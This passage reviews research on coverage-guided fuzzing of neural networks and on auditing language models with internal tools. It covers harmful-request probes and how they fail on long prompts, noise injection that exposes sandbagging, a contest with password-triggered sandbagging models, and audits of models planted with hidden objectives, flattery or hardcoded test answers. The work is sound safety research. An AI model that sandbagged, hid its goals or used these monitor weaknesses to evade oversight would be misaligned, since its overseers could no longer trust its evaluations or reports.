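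### TensorFuzz and distance between activations

TensorFuzz compared guided fuzzing with random search. Its fuzzer treats a set of activations as one point in space, instead of using thresholds for individual units, and saves an input if its point is farther than a chosen distance from every stored point. Suppose the fuzzer tracks two units, has stored the points (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1), and uses a distance of 0.3. An input at (0.3, 0.8) is 0.14 from the first point, so the fuzzer discards it. An input at (0.8, 0.6) is 0.51 from the nearest stored point, so the fuzzer saves it.

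Odena and Goodfellow tried this on three tasks:

1. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns when arithmetic fails. No MNIST image triggered it. TensorFuzz found a failing image in all ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples.
2. They cut a classifier's numbers from 32 bits to 16 and looked for images that the two versions labelled differently. The versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. By adding limited noise, TensorFuzz found a disagreement near 70% of the images it tried. Random search found none with the same number of mutations.
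3. They trained a small language model on Shakespeare and changed the opening text it had to continue. The oracle reported a word repeated too many times or any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, both methods produced repetitions, but TensorFuzz produced six of the forbidden words and random search produced one.

These differences are large, and the first two oracles need no human judgement. However, the language-model comparison used only one run of each method. The paper also describes the random search only briefly and doesn't make clear whether it could build on earlier mutations. If it couldn't, part of TensorFuzz's lead came from having a growing corpus, regardless of how inputs were chosen for it.

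An outside observer could sometimes see the activations that the fuzzer tracked. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking the logits, the scores a network gives to each possible answer, or the layer just before them. A tester who receives the logits could apply the same rule without access to the network's internals. The Shakespeare task is better evidence that internal access helps, because the fuzzer tracked the model's hidden state after the model had processed the opening text.

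### Studies that found no benefit

Critics soon questioned whether these signals were related to failure, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues summarise several of their studies. Li and colleagues (2019) found no correlation between the number of misclassified natural images in a test set and its coverage. They argued that the criteria are too coarse for adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause an error, and too fine for ordinary mistakes. They also saw no advantage over established gradient methods for making adversarial images. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that considering neuron coverage when generating tests produced fewer useful inputs. Their experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR, two collections of small images.

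Dong and colleagues compared 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Networks with high coverage weren't reliably more robust to attack, and retraining that raised coverage didn't reliably improve robustness. The coverage criteria correlated with one another, which suggests that they measure something in common other than robustness.

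Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested a more realistic task. They altered photographs of crowds and counted an image as a bug if the detector's precision fell to 60% or less of its value on the original, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. In some runs, the altered image also had to reach higher coverage than the original. They then retrained the detector with the bugs added to its training data. The table shows the average improvement over the original detector:

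| How they altered the images | Tested on | Coverage required | Coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Clean images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial attack | Clean images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial attack | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial attack | Adversarial images | 63.5% | 67.2% |

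Ignoring coverage gave slightly better results in five of the six comparisons, but each average without coverage comes from only two retrained detectors, compared with eight for coverage. Filtering by coverage could also have left fewer images for retraining. More importantly, the study used coverage to filter bugs that the search had already found. It is therefore good evidence that coverage doesn't pick out the most useful failures for retraining, but weaker evidence on whether coverage helps a fuzzer reach them.

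### Replies and finer measures

Supporters of activation coverage have mostly replied with new criteria. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sun and colleagues, argues for counting pairs of units in neighbouring layers instead of single units. A pair is covered when both units change sign between two inputs and no other unit in the first unit's layer does, which isolates the first unit's influence on the second. Checking every pair of inputs takes a lot of computation, so Xie and colleagues left such criteria out of DeepHunter. Another proposal, surprise adequacy, measures how much an input's activations differ from those produced by the training data.

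A different defence is that coverage measures the variety of a test set and shouldn't have to predict errors. Such a measure would still be useful, but it has limits. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high coverage may mean only that the tests share the training data's biases. For example, if a network never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs, it may have no unit whose inactivity would reveal that the tests omit them.

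### Coverage criteria for language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested both defences on language models, including BERT, GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of the set. In one, small changes such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer unchanged. In the other, similar changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made the answer wrong. If coverage is sensitive to errors, the second set should add much more of it than the first. The table shows the increase in percentage points for three of the criteria, with harmless changes first and errors second:

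| Criterion | Decoder-only models | Encoder-only models | Encoder-decoder models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |

Ren and colleagues measured the extra coverage from errors at just 0.32% across all criteria. Many of the differences were statistically significant but far too small to help a fuzzer pick out dangerous texts. Plain neuron coverage was a partial exception on decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, where errors added about twice as much coverage as harmless changes.

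NLC, one of the newer criteria, measures how the activations within a layer vary together. Adding test texts sometimes lowered its value, because texts similar to earlier ones reduced the overall variation. A revised version ignores such texts, but its result depends on the order of the tests.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample. The coverage criteria ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification cases and 18 of 22 text-generation cases.

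The researchers also used coverage to choose which changes to make to a text. This raised the number of error-causing texts only slightly, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. They averaged each unit's activation over all the words in a text, so the average could have hidden a brief but important change. The models are also small and old by current standards.

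An earlier tool, *CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021), applied coverage to models that read computer code. It changes programs in ways that don't affect what they do, such as renaming a variable or adding a loop that never runs. From ten kinds of change, it picks the one that activates the most new units, and it repeats this up to three times per program. These programs reduced the performance of one transformer model by 85%. The drop can't be credited to coverage alone, because it also includes the effect of the changes themselves.

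### Faster fuzzing without a better signal

Recent progress in fuzzing image classifiers has come largely from speed. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) describes a fuzzer that runs the whole search on many images at once, including mutation, coverage recording and the oracle, which checks whether a small permitted change to an image alters its label. On three traffic-sign recognition networks, the fuzzer found about 75,000 violations, compared with 19,000 for a version that handled one image at a time, and processed images about five times as fast.

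Both versions reached 100% neuron coverage on the traffic signs, so coverage can't explain the fourfold gap. Zhang and Sui attribute the gap mainly to speed. Once coverage was full, no image could activate a new unit, so the fuzzer saved only images that caused violations. On average, half of its mutations also followed gradients towards an error. On the other two benchmarks, the batch version reached higher coverage and found more violations, but it also ran 34 to 40 times as fast, and no experiment on any of the three benchmarks switched coverage off.

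### Why a threshold is not an edge

The case for neuron coverage rests on an analogy with statement coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) states that tests are more likely to expose a problem when they run more of a program's statements, and that for a network, active units should take the place of statements. But running a statement and activating a unit make different things possible.

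In the picture parser, a file that takes the edge from A to B has passed one check and can now reach the next. But when a unit's activation rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the next layer only performs the same multiplications on a slightly different number.

Whether a unit passes the threshold can even depend on how the network's weights are scaled. Many networks use units that output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. Suppose such a unit has an activation of 0.3, and the next layer multiplies it by 4, giving 1.2. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights raises the activation to 0.6, but the product is still 1.2. The network gives the same output for every input, yet the unit now passes a threshold of 0.5. Renumbering a program's edges does not affect AFL's coverage in this way.

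Zero is a more meaningful dividing line for these units because it determines whether a unit contributes anything to the next layer. But if the fuzzer counts units one at a time, coverage can stop increasing after a few dozen images. Counting combinations could make nearly every image count as new, because even a small digit classifier with 268 units has up to 2²⁶⁸ combinations of active and inactive units. TensorFuzz's minimum distance is a compromise between these extremes, but the tester has to choose the distance.

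Activations could still guide a search if inputs with unusual activations were more likely than others to produce failures when mutated. That is plausible for TensorFuzz's first task. Unsafe arithmetic tends to fail on extreme values, and a fuzzer that saves inputs whose activations are far from those already seen will tend to collect such values. Gradients were little help there because an ordinary number can't be measurably close to "not a number". For misclassified images, gradients already point towards the failure, so coverage has less to add.

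### What a convincing test would need

The comparison would need at least three fuzzers with the same starting inputs, mutations, oracle and computing time, including any time spent recording activations. One would save inputs that produce new activations. Another would save the same number of inputs at random, to separate the value of the signal from the value of a growing corpus. A third would save inputs that produce unusual outputs, to test whether access to the network's internals adds anything to observing its outputs.

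The test should also count distinct failures, since thousands of altered images may expose the same weakness. One way to group failures is to retrain the network to fix one and check which others disappear, although retraining can also change unrelated behaviour.

Researchers could then trace each failure back through the inputs that led to it, as Wang and colleagues did for crashes. If the fuzzer regularly reached failures through inputs with new activations but ordinary outputs, and the other two fuzzers missed those failures in repeated runs, that would be strong evidence that the activations guided the search.

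## Internal signals in audits of language models

Auditors of language models seldom use activations to choose the next input, although Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, reported in August 2026 that activations had served as search feedback in safety tests. More often, auditors use internal access in one of these ways:

| Method | Internal access | What the auditor does with it | What counts as finding a fault |
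|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations for one text | Turns them into a score with a small trained classifier | The score passes a threshold |
| Noise injection | Permission to change weights or activations | Disturbs the model at random and repeats a test | The disturbed model does much better than the original |
| Audit with internal tools | Activations or gradients, usually summarised | Forms a suspicion and checks it by questioning the model | In experiments, the auditor's guess matches the planted behaviour |

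None of these methods requires a full account of how the model works.

### Probes that score activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at every layer for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. The probe multiplies each of a token's activations at one layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give the token a score. It then averages the scores over the whole text and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. People supply labelled examples, and training finds the weights that best separate the examples by label, so nobody has to know what any single activation stands for.

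Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation. But averaging the probe's scores across tokens fails on long prompts. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, ordinary tokens score −1 and the threshold is 0. A prompt with 20 tokens of each kind averages 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 ordinary ones, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request.

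The researchers' selected probe gives more weight to some tokens than others, averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text of each prompt and classified it:

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
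| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Gemini had a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe (2.04% compared with 2.64%), but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Internal access therefore made monitoring much cheaper, but not more accurate. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. These error rates come from research tests and may differ in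 actual use.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million short prompts are attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts. This is one reason to pass doubtful cases to a slower check.

A probe can also pick up information that the model's answer leaves out. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a test on pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. On kinds of weakness that were not in its training data, the probe scored the vulnerable version higher in 61% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model's written verdicts were right about both versions in only 1% to 13% of pairs, because it usually gave the same verdict for both. But much of the probe's advantage disappeared when the researchers had the model reason step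 by step and read its preference from the scores it gave to each possible answer, and the remaining lead was small and not always significant.

Thresholds also need checking after every update to the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates changed a fixed threshold's rate of false alarms, while the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. Testers who checked only the ranking would have missed most of these failures, but running the probe on a trusted set of harmless prompts and counting the alarms exposed most of them.

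In fuzzing terms, a probe is an oracle. It applies a pattern learned from examples, unlike AddressSanitizer, which applies a rule about memory that holds for almost any program. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect has no examples to train a probe on.

### Adding noise to the model

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, for example to make a model look less dangerous than it is. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) looked for sandbagging by adding random numbers to models' weights. They reasoned that noise should hardly ever help a model already doing its best. In a sandbagging model, noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying skill.

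They tried 100 levels of noise, repeated the sweep five times, and divided the best score by the score without noise. A model that rises from 40% to 60% has an improvement ratio of 1.5. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | How it sandbagged | Ratio, normal | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.05 | 2.48 |
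| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, maths problems | Password | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The developers had trained the model in the last row to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A classifier that used only the improvement ratio distinguished sandbagging models from normal ones with 96% accuracy, including on models it had not seen in training.

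Some of the largest ratios are less impressive than they look. A ratio above 10 means Phi-3-medium scored below 10% without noise, while guessing on four-choice questions gives about 25%. Noise could therefore more than double the score by stopping the model from following its instruction to answer wrongly, even if it recovered no knowledge. A score that far below chance would also make an auditor suspicious even without internal access. The maths results are harder to explain this way, because guesses are rarely right.

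Mistral Large underperformed without being told to, after reading a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It solved two thirds of a set of 30 problems, and two of the noisy versions solved all 30. However, the original model gave the note as its reason for answering wrongly in its written reasoning, so an auditor could have found this case by reading the output.

The signal was much weaker on models built to be hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested noise on two models trained to imitate a weaker model. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where these models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. It was typically about 2 for models that had only been told to underperform.

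Fabien Roger, one of Tice's co-authors, tested a related method in a 2025 post, *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*. He mostly added noise to activations in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one test, a square marked the correct answer in every example. When the square marked a wrong answer to a new question, Qwen usually chose that answer and seldom mentioned the square when asked why. Qwen mentioned the square more often with noise added. When Roger removed the squares from the examples, Qwen never mentioned one, even with noise, so the noise had not simply made it produce the word at random.

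Roger had less success with a password-locked maths model. Noise didn't improve its performance when it always chose the most likely next word, and helped only slightly when it sampled words at random, even with the best of 100 disturbances. Training the model on the successful answers didn't really help either. He called the results "lukewarm" but considered the approach promising for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a noisy model that reveals a secret signal once in 10,000 attempts is still useful to a tester who can recognise the signal.

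This is only partly like grey-box fuzzing. Roger notes that software fuzzers vary a program's inputs, while he varied the model. Tice and colleagues call their access "grey-box" because the tester may change the weights without reading their values. But the tester has no internal record to help choose the next disturbance, so the search is closer to blind fuzzing applied to weights instead of files. Roger also tried MELBO, which trains a disturbance to change the model's later activations as much as possible. MELBO does use an internal signal to guide its search, and it was more efficient than random noise at getting Qwen to mention the square. But it still searches for disturbances, not for inputs that a user might send.

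### A contest over hidden ability

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest to test methods for detecting sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones sandbagged. Cedar sandbagged on most tasks, Oak sandbagged only on computer-security puzzles, and Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign.

Cedar and Oak were copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate one with eight billion unless the input contained a password. Oak's password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in a list of software tools.

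In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only Oak correctly. It judged all three benign models to be sandbagging and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

Methods based on outputs failed on Cedar because its mistakes looked like those of a real weaker model. These methods also raised false alarms, including one on Yew, which was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. Although the blue team already had that small model as a trusted reference, it put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, partly because it expected a larger model to do better.

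The probes gave better evidence. The blue team had trained them on activations recorded after telling each model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The probe scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tasks. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had trained Baobab and Oak to use to cause false alarms, and they didn't help detect Oak's sandbagging. The blue team couldn't tell which alarms to trust, so it gave the probes little weight. A developer can check the memory access that a sanitizer reports, but a high probe score comes with no comparable evidence.

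In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a task and measured how much their scores rose. Its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. The team ran out of time to try this training on Oak's security puzzles, where a later test showed a gain of about 35 percentage points.

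Training also improved some benign models. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred. Training requires access to the weights, but nobody has to interpret them.

With one blue team and so few models, the contest can't give reliable detection rates. It also had no second team restricted to outputs, so it doesn't measure how much the probes would have helped a team that trusted them.

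### Comparing auditors with and without internal tools

A fair test of internal tools gives the same auditor the same task with and without them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found an objective that the researchers had hidden in a model. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor.

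Researchers built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. A second AI model decided whether any guess was right.

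With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The three best tools read only the model's outputs:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Let the model continue raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Let it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of its answer for it | 51.6% |

These tools worked well only with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts; without it, success stayed at about 35%. The tools may also require more than public access, since not every provider lets users bypass the chat format or write the start of the model's answer.

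The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features with short descriptions, and activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words. Steering, another of the tools, adds a chosen pattern to the activations to push the model towards, say, honesty. On average, the benefit of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

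| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all four groups, the gain is close to zero, but individual cases could differ widely. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two output-only tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find this, but having the model write user messages did, because many of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic.

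The agent didn't always guess correctly when it had useful evidence. One model wrote code that returned the expected test answers without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, as the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them. A stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

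Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, asked whether internal tools still help when an auditor has already made good use of the outputs. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others:

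| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (gradient-based) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were truthful. When they weren't, only the gradient-based methods helped. They estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision, whereas most of the other readings mainly reflected which facts were present. Circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the computation, did no better than using the ten decisions alone.

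Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool provides about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already has from past decisions and explanations. If I is 0.005, even a perfect auditor can gain at most 5 percentage points. If the outputs already reveal everything the tool shows, both I and the gain are zero.

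A simple program without internal access came close to the gradient method. It took a vote among decision rules that fitted the ten examples and reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings, though it had the advantage of being given the form of the rules. Internal information helped more when examples were scarce. With only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching added about 10 points on models without truthful explanations.

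The auditor also couldn't choose its ten questions. A real auditor could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision flipped, which would reveal much of what the gradients show.

Later results are mixed too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases in clinical settings. The auditing agent had 15 turns, and each use of an internal tool took up two turns. All three internal tools helped it identify racial bias, but one of them, steering, reduced its success at identifying age bias. Audits without internal tools were much more successful on models that often stated their bias openly (correlation 0.79).

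All these comparisons used planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary considerably with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training may leave unusually readable traces in a model, which would make planted behaviours easier to find.

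### How much access an audit needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's outputs. Cedar is evidence for this, since its outputs misled the blue team and training exposed it. AuditBench shows that internal access doesn't automatically make an auditor more successful. These results are compatible, because a method can be necessary to find a few well-hidden faults and still add little on average.

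*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives evidence about how the system behaves, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than wider access. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, because the minimum access for an informative audit may still be insufficient.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a model they have to explain. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now chooses practical safety problems and measures progress on test tasks. By that standard, the Gemini probes are a success if they catch attacks with little compute, even if nobody can say exactly what they detect. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says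 that one influence on this change was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

The case for complete explanation is that a search can miss hidden behaviour. An auditor who tries a million prompts and finds nothing has learned little about a trigger that none of them contained. Oak's trigger was two missing spaces, and few testers would think to vary the spacing. A probe that raises no alarm rules out, at best, the patterns it was trained to detect. Only an account of how the model computes its answers could show, in principle, that no input produces the hidden behaviour.

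Current methods are far from providing such an account. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits its tools revealed took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Some of what the tools showed could also be an artefact of the method. Even a full explanation of how a model processes one prompt would not rule out a fault on another. Anthropic still described this research as one of its highest-risk, highest-reward investments.

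Some researchers expect AI agents to make up for the limits of individual tools by combining many of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, argues that a model's deception should be difficult to hide from a capable enough agent with a wide range of tools. But it reports that current internal tools, such as activation oracles, have not clearly helped auditing agents.
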